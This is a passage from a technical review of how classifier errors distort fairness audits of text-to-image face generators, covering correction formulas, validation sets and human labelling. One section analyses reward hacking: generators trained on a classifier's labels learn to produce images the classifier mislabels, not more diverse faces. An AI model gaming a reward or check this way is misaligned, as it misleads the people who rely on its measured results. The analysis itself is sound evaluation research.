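The first term is the men counted as women and the second is the women counted as men. They cancel when p* equals (1 − α1) / ((1 − α0) + (1 − α1)). If the classifier is equally accurate for both groups, they cancel when the true share is 50%, and otherwise the measured share is closer to 50% than the true share is.

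Teo and colleagues showed this distortion with sets of CelebA photographs mixed in known proportions. Their classifier for black hair was right for 88.1% of one class and 88.7% of the other. When one class made up 50% of the photographs, the classifier estimated its share at 50.0%, but when it made up 90%, the estimate was 80.2%.

When a classifier is more accurate for one gender than the other, its errors cancel at a share other than 50%. Teo and colleagues' best gender classifier, ResNet-18, recognised 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men in photographs, so its errors cancel when 24% of the faces are women. According to the human labels in GenData, 64.2% of StyleGAN2's faces are women. Out of 1,000 such faces, ResNet-18 should miss 34 of the 642 women and count 6 of the 358 men as women, giving 61.4%. The measured share was 61.0%, which is 3.2 percentage points too low, or 4.98% of the true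 share, although the classifier's average accuracy is about 97%.

Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a smaller relative error. CLIP's average accuracy was 98.7%, but it overstated the share of women by 9.14% (1.7 percentage points) among the faces Stable Diffusion generated when prompted for "an individual". CLIP mislabels 2.5% of men as women, which noticeably inflated the women's share because only 18.6% of those faces were women.

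A fairness score can magnify such errors because it measures distance from balance. For two groups, the score that Fu and colleagues used is twice the smaller group's share. StyleGAN2 should get 0.72, but ResNet-18's labels give it 0.78, which makes the generator look fairer than it is.

### Whether small published gains are real

Teo and colleagues compared the 4.98% error with reported gains from fairer generators. One reweighting method changed the measured share by 2.35%, and two later methods improved on it by 0.75% and 0.32%. Because all three gains are smaller than the error, Teo and colleagues argue that the error casts doubt on such results.

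The comparison doesn't settle the matter, because much of the error is the same before and after an improvement. Rearranging the formula gives a straight line:

p̂ = (1 − α1) + (α0 + α1 − 1)p*.

If the classifier's two accuracies are the same for both generators, it shrinks the difference between their shares but does not change which share is larger. For ResNet-18 the slope is 0.93, so a true gain of one percentage point appears as 0.93 points. A gain smaller than the measurement error can therefore be real.

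The ranking of generators by fairness score is less reliable. ResNet-18 would measure a perfectly balanced generator at 48.2% women and a generator with 52% women at 50.1%, so the less balanced generator would get the better score.

Small changes in accuracy matter too. ResNet-18 correctly classified 98.4% of the men generated by StyleGAN2 but 96.6% of those generated by StyleSwin. When about 36% of the faces are men, that difference alone adds 0.6 percentage points to the measured share of women. The smallest published gain is a change from 42.43% to 42.57%, which can be attributed to a better generator only if the classifier's accuracy is known to have stayed almost exactly the same.

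### Working backwards to the true share

Solving the formula for p* gives the correction:

p* = (p̂ − (1 − α1)) / (α0 + α1 − 1).

For ResNet-18 on StyleGAN2, the corrected share is (0.610 − 0.017) / 0.930 = 0.638, close to the true share of 0.642. The same expression is the point estimate in CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement), Teo and colleagues' method for correcting fairness measurements.

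CLEAM also gives an interval. The auditor classifies 30 batches of 400 images and calculates the mean m and standard deviation σ of the 30 measured shares. The ends of the 95% interval are

(m ± 1.96σ/√30 − (1 − α1)) / (α0 + α1 − 1).

The table shows Teo and colleagues' results for gender on StyleGAN2, where the true share of women is 64.2%. All figures are percentages, and the errors are relative to the true share.

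| Classifier | Accuracy, women / men | Measured share | Error | Corrected share | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.7 / 98.3 | 61.0 | 4.98 | 63.8 | 0.62 |
| ResNet-34 | 93.2 / 97.6 | 59.6 | 7.17 | 63.4 | 1.25 |
| MobileNetV2 | 93.8 / 97.5 | 60.7 | 5.45 | 63.7 | 0.78 |
| VGG-16 | 80.1 / 91.9 | 53.2 | 17.13 | 63.6 | 0.93 |
| **Average** | | | **8.68** | | **0.90** |

VGG-16's labels made a generator that produces almost two women for every man look nearly balanced. After correction, the results from all four classifiers are within half a percentage point of each other. However, applying the formula to the published accuracies and measured shares gives 63.0% for ResNet-34 and 62.6% for VGG-16, which don't quite match the corrected figures. With these recalculated values, the average error would be about 1.4%, still a large improvement. For CLIP on Stable Diffusion, the correction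 reduced the average error over four prompts from 5.75% to 0.44%.

The corrected intervals are less reliable than the point estimates. For gender on StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, three of the eight miss the true share, although a 95% interval should rarely do so. All of the uncorrected intervals miss the true share.

One likely reason is that CLEAM treats the accuracies as exact, whereas the auditor has to estimate them from a limited number of faces. If N is the total number of classified images, a standard approximation that includes this uncertainty is

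Var(p*) ≈ [p̂(1 − p̂)/N + p*²Var(α0) + (1 − p*)²Var(α1)] / (α0 + α1 − 1)².

If ResNet-18's accuracies were measured on 1,000 photographs of each gender, for example, the interval for StyleGAN2 would widen from about ±0.9 to ±1.4 percentage points. Classifying more generated images would not remove the extra width.

### Several groups and label-shift correction

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) developed a general version of this correction in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* and traced earlier forms to epidemiology in the 1960s. The correction assumes label shift, meaning that only the group proportions may change.

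Their method, Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), works for any number of groups. Let cᵢⱼ be the probability that the classifier gives label i to a face whose true label is j. The measured share of group i is then

p̂ᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼp*ⱼ.

In matrix form this is p̂ = Cp*, where C is the confusion matrix with each true label's entries expressed as proportions. The corrected shares are p* = C⁻¹p̂. Teo and colleagues propose the same equation to extend CLEAM to three labels.

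Consider a hypothetical race classifier with these error rates:

| Label given | True White | True Indian | True Latino |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| Indian | 5% | 65% | 35% |
| Latino | 5% | 30% | 50% |

If a generator produces 60% White, 10% Indian and 30% Latino faces, the classifier will label 59% White, 20% Indian and 21% Latino. The White share is nearly right, but the Indian share is doubled and the Latino share is nine points too low. Inverting the matrix recovers the true shares.

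The correction also magnifies chance variation when the classifier confuses two groups. If chance lowered the measured Indian share by one point to 19% and raised the Latino share by one point to 22%, the corrected figures would each shift by about four points, from 10% and 30% to about 6% and 34%. If Indian and Latino faces got exactly the same mix of labels, the matrix would have no inverse and no amount of data could separate the two groups. Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on the error that grows as the matrix gets closer to having no inverse.

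Merging the two groups avoids most, but not all, of the problem. In this example, the classifier labels 5% of Indian faces and 15% of Latino faces as White. Its accuracy on the merged group is therefore 95% if everyone in it is Indian and 85% if everyone is Latino. An auditor who assumes a single accuracy figure will make an error when the mix changes.

Teo and colleagues compared BBSE with CLEAM and found BBSE much less accurate. When ResNet-18 classified gender in StyleGAN2 images, BBSE's relative error was 3.38% and CLEAM's was 0.62%. They suggest that BBSE corrects for label shift but not for other causes of error.

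That explanation is hard to accept, because the two methods solve the same equation. Lipton and colleagues' estimator, BBSE, also produces 63.8% when given the same confusion matrix and measured shares. The gap probably comes from the implementation, since Teo and colleagues describe calculating BBSE's weights, which are ratios of new to old group shares, and putting them into CLEAM's formula in place of the accuracies. Both methods also assume that the classifier's accuracy for each group stays the same on the new images.

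### When the accuracies don't carry over

The assumption held well enough for the correction to work on Teo and colleagues' portraits. Using DeepFace to label Stable Diffusion 2.1 images is a harder case, because it correctly labelled only 51.1% of women, compared with 99.6% of men, in Doh and colleagues' test with neutral prompts.

Suppose the generator draws women and men equally often. DeepFace's measured share of women will be

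0.5 × 0.511 + 0.5 × 0.004 = 0.2575,

or about 26%. An auditor who knows about CLEAM might correct this with accuracies of 0.95 for women and 0.98 for men, close to those on DeepFace's own test portraits:

(0.2575 − 0.02) / 0.93 = 0.255.

The corrected estimate is still 26%, almost unchanged, because the assumed accuracies describe a classifier that makes few mistakes. With 1,000 images, the 95% interval would run from about 23% to 28%, which is narrow but far from the true share.

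With the right accuracies, the corrected share of women is (0.2575 − 0.004) / 0.507 = 0.50. Dividing by 0.507 nearly doubles the standard error, from 1.4 to 2.7 percentage points, so the auditor would need about four times as many images to get back to the original precision. The accuracies also assume that each image matches its prompt. If Stable Diffusion drew some men when asked for women, a correction based on the 51.1% accuracy would overstate the share of women.

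If the formula gives an impossible result and sampling error is too small to explain it, the assumed accuracies are wrong. With accuracies of 0.95 and 0.98, for example, a measured share below 2% gives a negative estimate of the true share. But a plausible estimate, such as 26%, doesn't show that the accuracies are right.

### False differences between prompts and models

Lipton and colleagues prove that, under label shift and with an invertible confusion matrix, the measured shares for two sets of images differ only if the true shares differ. This guarantee does not hold when the classifier's accuracy changes with the prompt, as DeepFace's does.

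Suppose Stable Diffusion 2.1 draws equal numbers of women and men for both "happy" and "unhappy" prompts. DeepFace correctly labels 68.7% of the women for "happy" prompts, 11.3% of the women for "unhappy" prompts, and nearly all the men for both. If we assume it labels every man correctly, the measured share of women is 34% for "happy" and 6% for "unhappy", although the true share is 50% for both.

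Correcting both figures with one set of accuracies widens the gap between them, because the correction divides by a number below one and so enlarges every difference, including a false one. The shares become 35% and 4% with the assumed photograph accuracies, and 67% and 10% with the accuracies from neutral generated images. The auditor needs separate accuracies for each prompt, or a classifier whose accuracy barely changes from prompt to prompt. FairFace's accuracy for women in the same set of images stayed between 91.3% and 100%, so it could create a false difference of only about four percentage points on a balanced generator.

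Differences between models can be just as misleading. DeepFace's accuracy for neutral women was 76.5% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. If both versions produced equal numbers of women and men, DeepFace would label 26% of the faces from the older version as women, and 38% of those from 3.5. Fu and colleagues' score would rise from about 0.52 to 0.77, which would look like substantial progress.

The higher accuracy may be partly due to a change in how attractive the generated women are. Doh and colleagues used CLIP to compare neutral faces with faces generated as "attractive" or "unattractive". The neutral women from Stable Diffusion 2.1 were more similar to the unattractive faces, while those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 were more similar to the attractive ones. DeepFace recognises "attractive" women as women more often, so a generator that beautifies women can appear to draw more of them even when it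 doesn't.

The choice of fairness score affects how much such errors distort the result. *HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses normalised entropy, which for k groups is −Σpᵢ log pᵢ / log k. It is 1 for equal shares and 0 when only one group appears. A measured share of 26% gives an entropy of 0.82, which is much closer to a perfect score than Fu and colleagues' 0.52.

But Chen and colleagues' overall index, MGBI, also depends on how a generator responds to nine loaded descriptions, including "aggressive", "poor" and "unprofessional". This part of the index uses the 10th percentile of the diversity scores, so the descriptions with the lowest measured diversity count most. If a classifier failed on some of them as DeepFace fails on "unhappy" women, those errors would dominate this part of the index. A gender-balanced set measured as 6% women has a normalised entropy of 0.31, when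 the correct value is 1. Chen and colleagues trained their own classifier, SpaFreq, partly on about 20,000 generated portraits, which may make it less prone to such errors.

### Using a classifier to balance the output

Developers use classifiers both to count faces and to decide what a generator should produce. In the second case, labelling errors affect the images themselves.

The simplest approach is to select outputs. Suppose a developer runs a balanced generator and keeps the first 50 faces that DeepFace labels "woman" and the first 50 it labels "man". At DeepFace's accuracies for neutral images, nearly all of the first group would be women, but so would about a third of the second. The final set would contain about 66 women and 34 men, although DeepFace's labels would be evenly split. The women in the first group would also be those whose faces are easiest for DeepFace to classify correctly.

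Another approach adjusts the generator until the counts match a target. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a loop that crops the faces, labels them with CLIP and changes the weight of each group according to how far its measured share is from an equal share. The loop stops when the measured distribution is close enough to the target, so the measured share p̂ ends up at about 50%, but the true share p* may still be different.

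When CLIP labels 50% of the generated faces as women, the true share would be 49%, based on its accuracies from Teo and colleagues, which is close enough for most purposes. With DeepFace's accuracies for neutral images, the true share would be 98%. For "unhappy" faces, the share DeepFace labels as women could never reach 50%, because it would be only 11% even if every face were a woman's. *DebiasPI* (2025), which also steers a generator towards chosen group shares, lists unreliable labels from the external classifier among its limitations.

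### When training exploits the classifier's mistakes

These examples assume that the classifier's accuracy stays fixed while the group shares change. Training a generator on a classifier's labels can also change the accuracy. If the target label is "woman", the training gives the same reward for an image of a woman as for an image of a man with some detail that makes the classifier label him "woman".

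Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, saw this happen. Their method trains Stable Diffusion 1.5 in repeated steps:

1. The generator produces a batch of 24 images for a prompt such as "a photo of the face of a librarian, a person". A classifier estimates the probability that each face is male or female.
2. The method works out which faces would need to change to reach the target distribution with the smallest total change in these probabilities. A face that the classifier rates as 55% male is a better candidate for becoming a woman than one it rates as 99% male.
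3. The method traces the remaining error back through the classifier and the generator, and adjusts the generator so that future faces are more likely to get the desired labels. It skips faces whose target gender is too uncertain.

Further terms in the training objective keep each picture similar to the original and each face similar to photographs of real people.

Shen and colleagues trained separate classifiers for the evaluation. They measured gender bias as the difference between the shares of men and women, averaged over 50 occupations not used in training. They also compared training different parts of the generator: a few artificial words added to the prompt, the text encoder that turns the prompt into numbers, or the U-Net that produces the image. The last two columns show the new images' similarity to the originals, measured with CLIP and DINO, another general-purpose image model.

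| Part trained | Gender bias | CLIP similarity | DINO similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | – | – |
| Added words | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Text encoder | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| U-Net | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Text encoder and U-Net | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

By these numbers, training the U-Net removes as much bias as training the text encoder and changes the pictures less. But when Shen and colleagues looked at the images, they found that training the U-Net could damage skin texture and produce faces whose predicted gender disagreed with what a person would see. The same problem may explain the high similarity scores, because slightly altering the texture of a man's face changes the picture much less than replacing him with a woman.

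Only the lead author judged these mismatches, and the paper gives examples but no rate, so it isn't clear how much of the measured improvement was false. Still, the separate evaluation classifiers did not detect the problem, because they gave the U-Net version scores as good as the others'. Shen and colleagues recommend training the prompt or the text encoder instead, so that the generator changes its overall depiction of a person rather than low-level pixels.

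*LightFair* (2025), which also leaves the U-Net unchanged, checks for ambiguous faces by counting how many of 100 images of doctors have a predicted probability of being male between 0.45 and 0.55. It reports that few do. This check can catch androgynous faces that the classifier is unsure about, but not a man it confidently labels a woman, which is the result that training against a classifier tends to reward.

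### Rewards based on group counts

Chen and colleagues train generators with reinforcement learning, in which images that earn a higher reward become more likely. For each prompt, their method produces N images and counts how many get each label. With two groups, an image in a group of Nₖ images earns approximately

log((N − Nₖ) / Nₖ).

If a batch contains ten faces labelled "man" and two labelled "woman", each face in the smaller group gets a reward of about +1.6 and each face in the larger group gets about −1.6. A man mislabelled as a woman also gets +1.6, so training leads the generator to produce more images like that one. The higher the classifier's error rate on a type of face, the easier it is for the generator to increase its reward without drawing more women.

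Chen and colleagues discuss reward hacking, the risk that a generator learns to raise its reward without becoming more diverse, and propose ways to limit it. However, SpaFreq supplies both the training reward and the labels for MGBI, so a higher MGBI after training could mean either that the generator became more diverse or that it got better at producing images that SpaFreq labels in the way the reward favours.

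Adding automatic judges helps only if they have different weaknesses. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined widely used rewards for beauty, human preference and agreement with the prompt. Each produced its own distortions, but none penalised structural errors in the images. Two gender classifiers trained on the same photographs could similarly mislabel the same images.

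Rewards unrelated to gender might also affect the count. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that models trained to predict human preferences favour attractive faces. It edited one attribute of a face at a time and measured how the reward changed. If a developer trains a generator on such a reward, the women it draws may become more attractive, and DeepFace may then recognise more of them as women. This would raise the measured share of women even if the true share stayed the same, but no one appears to have tested it directly.

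### Checking the gains with people

Human annotators can detect a false gain that a second classifier would miss. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) added human labels because a classifier's predictions "could be erroneous". Annotators of different genders, races and nationalities labelled 500 images per model, 25 for each of 20 professions. According to their labels, the debiasing method reduced the gender gap from 0.472 to 0.372 and the racial gap from 0.723 to 0.589, which supports the improvement the classifier had measured.

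Human labels can't show whether a gain will carry over to another generator. When Shen and colleagues applied the same method to Stable Diffusion 1.5 with their own prompts, the model's gender bias, as measured by a classifier, rose from 0.67 to 0.98. They tried several combinations of generator, prompt and training occupations, and the bias rose in some and fell in others.

The design of a human check also matters. In *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), two annotators independently labelled gender, ethnicity and apparent age. They saw one image at a time in random order, without knowing whether it came from the original or the modified generator, so that their expectations about the method would not influence their labels. The study also had GPT-4o label every image and tested whether its results were statistically equivalent to the human ones.

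*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) used human annotators more sparingly. Three annotators checked whether the modified generator still produced the gender specified in a prompt, but only for the five prompts with the lowest CLIP scores. This saves work and should find obvious failures. However, the annotators are unlikely to see an image that shows the wrong gender and still gets a high CLIP score. A random sample from all the prompts would give such images the same chance of inspection as any other.

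## Whether validation on generated images solves the problem

An auditor can measure a classifier's accuracy on generated images before trusting its counts. This takes a validation set, which is a collection of generated images with reference labels to compare with the classifier's. Without one, the auditor can only guess from the classifier's accuracy on photographs how it will do on a generator's output. Validation can show that a classifier is too inaccurate for an audit. For example, when Doh and colleagues scored DeepFace on a few hundred neutral faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1, it recognised only about half of the women as women.

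Wei and colleagues used a test on generated images to choose how to score attractiveness, and as a result decided against the network that had performed best on photographs.

How far an auditor can rely on such a test depends first on the reference labels.

### Prompt labels and generators that ignore the prompt

Using prompts as labels costs almost nothing, but if the prompt specifies a woman and the generator produces a man, a classifier that correctly labels the image "man" is marked wrong.

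Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023), in *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples*, measured how often Stable Diffusion's images matched the race and gender in the prompt. They generated people in 261 occupations, varying the race and gender, and checked 1,200 of the images by eye, 100 for each combination of six races and two genders. The image matched the prompt in 90.8% of cases. In 5.2%, the researchers could not make out the gender, usually because the person was facing away, and in 1% the person was out of frame or out of focus. In the remaining 3%, the generator failed to draw the requested gender. The table gives the number of these failures per 100 images.

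| Prompt asked for | White | Black | Indian | Asian | Middle Eastern | Latino |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 5 |
| A man | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The generator failed on 4.5% of the women and 1.7% of the men. Leaving aside the unreadable images, a classifier whose labels matched people's on every face would score about 95% on women and 98% on men against the prompt labels, and only 88% on Middle Eastern women. An auditor could easily mistake the generator's errors for bias in the classifier.

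The raw failure rate was probably higher, because Howard and colleagues had generated 100 candidates for each set of captions, used CLIP to discard images that matched their caption poorly, and kept at most the ten best versions.

Newer generators follow gender words more closely. In Wei and colleagues' test on 40,000 faces from eight generators, FairFace's gender label differed from the prompt for only 0.8%. FairFace will normally label a man as a man even when the prompt asked for a woman, so the generators can have drawn the wrong gender only about that often. DeepFace and InsightFace disagreed with the same prompts on about a fifth of the faces, and nearly all of those disagreements must be the classifiers' errors. Prompt labels from recent generators are therefore good enough to identify a classifier that is bad at labeling gender.

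The same reasoning doesn't work for race, because no classifier's labels match the prompts closely enough. Howard and colleagues saw no racial failures in their 1,200 images, but they were checking each image against its prompt, and knowing that a picture is meant to show a Latino man may make a person more likely to accept it as one. Wei and colleagues' raters did not see the prompts, and they often chose a different race from the one requested. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* nevertheless describes the race and gender in its validation prompts as "known for certain", and mentions no human check of the faces.

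Another classifier can't safely replace the human check. Howard and colleagues suggest using CLIP to remove images with the wrong gender, since it found 95% of the men and 99% of the women in their annotated sample. This is reasonable for cleaning up a dataset, but it makes validation circular. The filter would also remove correct images that CLIP misclassifies, so CLIP and any classifier with the same weaknesses would get near-perfect scores on the remaining images.

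Rosenberg, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) give a further reason for caution in *Limitations of Face Image Generation*. They edited generated faces to look older or younger, to smile, or to have facial hair or sunglasses, and asked paid raters whether each edit had worked. The raters judged between 51% and 90% of the edits correct, depending on the demographic group and the set of images. A CLIP-based score meant to detect successful edits correlated only weakly with the raters' answers (rank correlations between 0.09 and 0.35). These edits differ from gender or race words in a prompt, but "old" and "young" are close to the age words that auditors use.

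### Why "a young Asian woman" may be an easier face

Even if a generator follows every prompt, a validation set labelled by prompt can be misleading. An audit counts faces generated from neutral prompts, such as "a portrait of a person". Labelling the validation images by prompt requires prompts that name a group, and the added words can change how the faces look. "Woman" steers the generator towards features that mark a face as female, whereas the neutral prompt can also produce faces that are less clearly male or female.

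Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed that when they named a group directly, as in "an Indian man", the people in the pictures looked much alike. To get more variety, they switched to personal names, using lists of 20 ordinary and 30 celebrity names for each of eight groups. A validation set full of similar faces covers only a narrow part of the generator's range, and a hundred nearly identical faces provide less information than a hundred different ones.

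Suppose a classifier is right for 99% of clear faces and 60% of ambiguous ones, and that one in ten faces generated from neutral prompts is ambiguous. Its accuracy on the audited images is then 95%. If validation uses prompts that name a group, and these produce only clear faces, the measured accuracy will be 99%. When 20% of the audited faces are women, the classifier will label 22.9% as women. Correcting for the measured accuracy lowers this only to 22.4%, which removes less than a fifth of the error.

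Validation images can also be harder to classify than the images they stand in for, as may well be the case for gender in Wei and colleagues' study. Two-fifths of the faces in their validation set were meant to be under 20, whereas in the audit itself more than 80% of the neutral faces from six of the eight generators looked 20 to 39.

An auditor can correct for a different age mix by calculating accuracy separately for each age group and weighting the results to match the audited images. Ambiguity is harder to correct for because no prompt label records it, so the auditor would need people to look at the neutral images.

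### What human raters can and cannot settle

Human labels avoid both problems if people agree on what they see in a face. Wei and colleagues recruited 19 raters through personal contacts, and the raters spent about three seconds on each of 300 faces. Their labels matched the prompt for 89% of White faces and a higher share of Black and Asian faces, but they often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces.

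These results measure how well the raters' labels match the prompt, and that match can be poor even when the raters agree with one another. If 18 of the 19 raters call a face generated from a "Latino" prompt Middle Eastern, the face is clear but doesn't match the prompt. If their votes split almost evenly between three groups, the face is ambiguous. Both cases lower the raters' score, but only the second is an obstacle to validation, because in the first the auditor can replace the prompt label with the one that people chose.

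Wei and colleagues conclude that reliable human labels are not achievable for the three groups, but their accuracy figures don't establish this. They also remark that two generators draw "Indian" faces that resemble Latino ones, which suggests that at least some of the disagreement comes from the generators. The votes for each face would settle whether their conclusion is right.

The study's 5,700 judgements also cover only 50 faces for each race, about six from each generator. If the raters had all agreed on every face, the 89% for White faces would have a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, the same as if one person had done the labelling. Adding raters makes the label for each face more reliable, but it doesn't reduce the error that comes from sampling so few faces.

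Wei and colleagues' second study, on FairFace's internal representation of the faces, measured the separation between two groups as

S = d / √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/2),

where d is the distance between the centres of two groups, and σ₁ and σ₂ measure how far the faces in each group typically lie from their own centre. S was below 0.5 for every pair among Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces.

The prompts define the groups, so S would be low if the generators made the three groups look alike or if FairFace could not tell them apart. Repeating the calculation on photographs would help separate these explanations. If the groups were far apart in photographs but not in generated images, the generators would be the more likely cause.

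### What merging groups hides

Wei and colleagues cite these studies to justify merging the three groups into "Others". Merging can reduce the total variation distance, their measure of how far a generator's output is from a target, but can never increase it. For example, if the target is 15% Indian and 15% Latino, and a generator produces 30% Latino faces and no Indian ones, the mismatch adds 0.15 to the distance when the groups are separate but nothing when they are merged.

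The merged group also makes some results impossible to interpret. Its share fell by 9.9 percentage points when the prompt included "surprised" and rose by 4.7 points when it included "angry". Wei and colleagues decline to explain these changes because they can't tell which of the three groups grew or shrank, and one could have shrunk even when the merged group's share rose.

Auditors who want to know what viewers see can also count a face that half the raters call Latino and half call Middle Eastern as half of each. A category's true share is then its average share of the votes, which is defined even when raters disagree. This share depends on who the viewers are, so the raters should resemble the audience that the audit is about, and personal contacts may not resemble it.

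### How many labelled images an auditor needs

For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, one of the two researchers labelled 50 randomly chosen images by apparent gender, and DeepFace's labels matched for 48 of them (96%). The 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate is about 87% to 99%. Gupta and Brown acknowledge that the sample is small and had only one reviewer.

The figure for women is much less certain. DeepFace labelled 76.4% of the images from the four Stable Diffusion models as male, so a random sample of 50 should contain about 12 that it labelled female. If both mistakes were women labelled as men, DeepFace recognised 12 of 14 women, or 86%, with an interval from 60% to 96%.

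Some of Gupta and Brown's results hold despite this uncertainty. They argue that classifier errors could not plausibly explain such a large male majority. Even if DeepFace recognised every man but only 60% of the women, the true share of women would be 39%, so most of the people would still be men. Its accuracy for women is also unlikely to have been as low as the 51% that Doh and colleagues measured on Stable Diffusion 2.1, because that would have produced about 11 mistakes in the sample of 50 images instead of two.

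Their result for historically female occupations, such as nurse and librarian, is less secure. DeepFace labelled 57.6% of these images as male. If it correctly labels 85% of women and all men, the generators drew equal numbers of each, and the sample can't rule out those rates. Gupta and Brown give a p-value of about 10⁻²¹ for the male majority in these occupations, but it accounts only for chance in which images the generators produced and assumes that every label is right.

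Comparisons between generators are even weaker. The measured male share rose from 77.0% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 81.0% for Stable Diffusion XL. If 25% of each generator's images showed women and DeepFace made no mistakes on men, accuracies of 92% and 76% for women would produce this difference. The validation sample probably contained about three women from each generator, too few to detect such a gap in accuracy.

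The required number of images follows from the standard error of a measured accuracy, √(α(1 − α)/n), where n is the number of labelled images from the group. Solving for n gives

n = α(1 − α) / SE².

If a classifier is 90% accurate, estimating its accuracy with a standard error of two percentage points takes 0.09/0.0004 = 225 images, and reducing the error to one point takes 900. With images of 225 women and 225 men, an auditor who corrects a share near 50% for classifier error still has a margin of about ±3.5 points from uncertainty in the two accuracy estimates alone.

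Accuracy can change with the group, the prompt and the generator, so each combination needs its own 225 images. Wei and colleagues' audit covered eight generators, seven prompts and two genders, or 112 combinations, which would require 25,200 images. Splitting each gender into four racial groups would raise this to 100,800, nearly twice as many images as they audited.

Using prompts as labels makes it practical to test large samples. Wei and colleagues' test of six emotions included 250 women and 250 men for every combination of generator and emotion, enough to check FairFace's gender accuracy for each combination. But they published only the combined results for all eight generators.

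An auditor who uses human labels can't simply ask for more women. FairFace labelled 3% of the neutral faces from Proteus as female, and at that rate, finding 225 women by random sampling would take about 7,500 images.

Validation can be less precise when the measured effect is large. Wei and colleagues found that only 1.3% of the neutral faces were Black women who looked under 40, compared with the 5.3% expected from multiplying the world population shares. FairFace would have to miss three-quarters of such women for missed faces alone to explain this gap, and a few dozen labelled examples would be enough to rule that out.

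When a count is very small, misclassified faces from other groups could account for all of it. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium produced only six such faces in 1,000. If FairFace wrongly put 0.6% of everyone else in this group, all six could be mistakes. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.6%, an auditor would need to test FairFace on about 500 faces from outside the group and find no such errors.

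### When the accuracy doesn't carry over

Auditors would need far fewer labels if they could validate a classifier once and reuse the result. Teo and colleagues did something close to this when they corrected their counts of generated faces using accuracies measured on photographs, which they found closely approximated the accuracies on generated faces. For gender on StyleGAN2, the corrected shares were off by an average of 0.90%, or about 0.6 percentage points, so even perfect validation on generated images could not have reduced the error by more than that.

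Putting the accuracies for StyleGAN2 faces into the correction formula confirms that there was little error to correct. ResNet-18's estimate of the share of women moves from 63.8% to 64.3%, closer to the true share of 64.2%. VGG-16's estimate moves further from the true share, from the published 63.6% to 61.6%, though about half of that drop arises because the published figure doesn't quite match the formula. The correction improves the estimates of two of the four classifiers and worsens the other two, perhaps because Teo and colleagues did not use exactly the same images to measure the accuracies and the shares.

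Validation made little difference here because StyleGAN2 and the classifiers were trained on the same celebrity photographs. It would have mattered much more for DeepFace on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where replacing the accuracies measured on photographs with the correct ones for generated images changes the corrected share of women from 26% to 50%.

Teo and colleagues' test of CLIP is better evidence that accuracies can carry over from one prompt to another. They used the same pair of accuracies to correct the counts for four prompts with nearly the same meaning. Stable Diffusion drew 18.6% women for "an individual" and 54.8% for "a person", yet every corrected share was within half a percentage point of the human count. The wording apparently didn't affect how easy the women were to recognise. However, all four prompts asked for a photo of a face, and none mentioned an emotion or a style.

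How much goes wrong when the accuracy does change is easy to calculate. If the classifier's accuracy for men, α₁, stays the same, the corrected share of women is

p* × (α₀ + α₁ − 1) / (α₀′ + α₁ − 1),

where α₀ is its accuracy for women in the audited images and α₀′ its accuracy for women in the validation set. Suppose an auditor validates DeepFace on neutral faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where it recognises 76.5% of the women, and then audits version 2.1, where it recognises 51.1%. If it recognises 99.6% of the men from both versions, the auditor will estimate 33% women when the true share is 50%. The validation was sound, but it was for the wrong generator.

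A change of style can reduce accuracy more. FairFace is nearly perfect on photorealistic portraits but matched the gender labels people gave for only two-thirds of the faces in children's books.

The same problem arises with methods that alter a generator's output. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* validated FairFace only on unaltered images, although the method then changes each person's apparent gender and race. In a test on 445 steered images, FairFace's label matched the intended gender for 81% of the people and the intended race for 71%.

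FairFace made so few errors on the validation set that most of these mismatches probably occurred because the method failed to change the person. But half-changed faces could be the kind that FairFace misreads, and the paper lists classifier noise among the possible causes. Labelling a few hundred of the steered faces by hand would show how many of the mismatches are classifier errors.

### Combining human and classifier labels

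The surest way to make a validation set resemble the audited images is to draw it from them. The auditor picks a random sample of the images that the classifier has already labelled and asks people to label them too. A statistical method called prediction-powered inference combines the two kinds of label:

estimated share = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − fⱼ).

Here f is 1 if the classifier labels an image "woman" and 0 otherwise, and y codes the human label the same way. The first sum, over all N audited images, gives the measured share. The second, over the n images that people also labelled, estimates the error in that share.

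If a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 generates equal numbers of women and men, DeepFace will classify about 26% of 10,000 neutral images from it as women. In a random sample of 400 of these images, people should find about 98 women whom DeepFace classified as men and one man whom it classified as a woman. The second term is then (98 − 1)/400, or 24 percentage points, and the estimate is 50%.

The auditor doesn't need to know DeepFace's accuracy for either gender, or assume that it matches the accuracy on any other set of images. The classifier's quality affects only the margin of error, because the variance of the estimate is

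Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n.

If the classifier is usually right, y − f is nearly always zero, so the second term is small. The table compares the options for this example. The better classifier is right for 97% of women and 99% of men.

| Labels used | Estimated share of women | 95% margin, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from DeepFace | 26% | ±0.9 |
| 400 from people | 50% | ±4.9 |
| 10,000 from DeepFace and 400 from people | 50% | ±4.3 |
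| 10,000 from the better classifier and 400 from people | 50% | ±1.7 |

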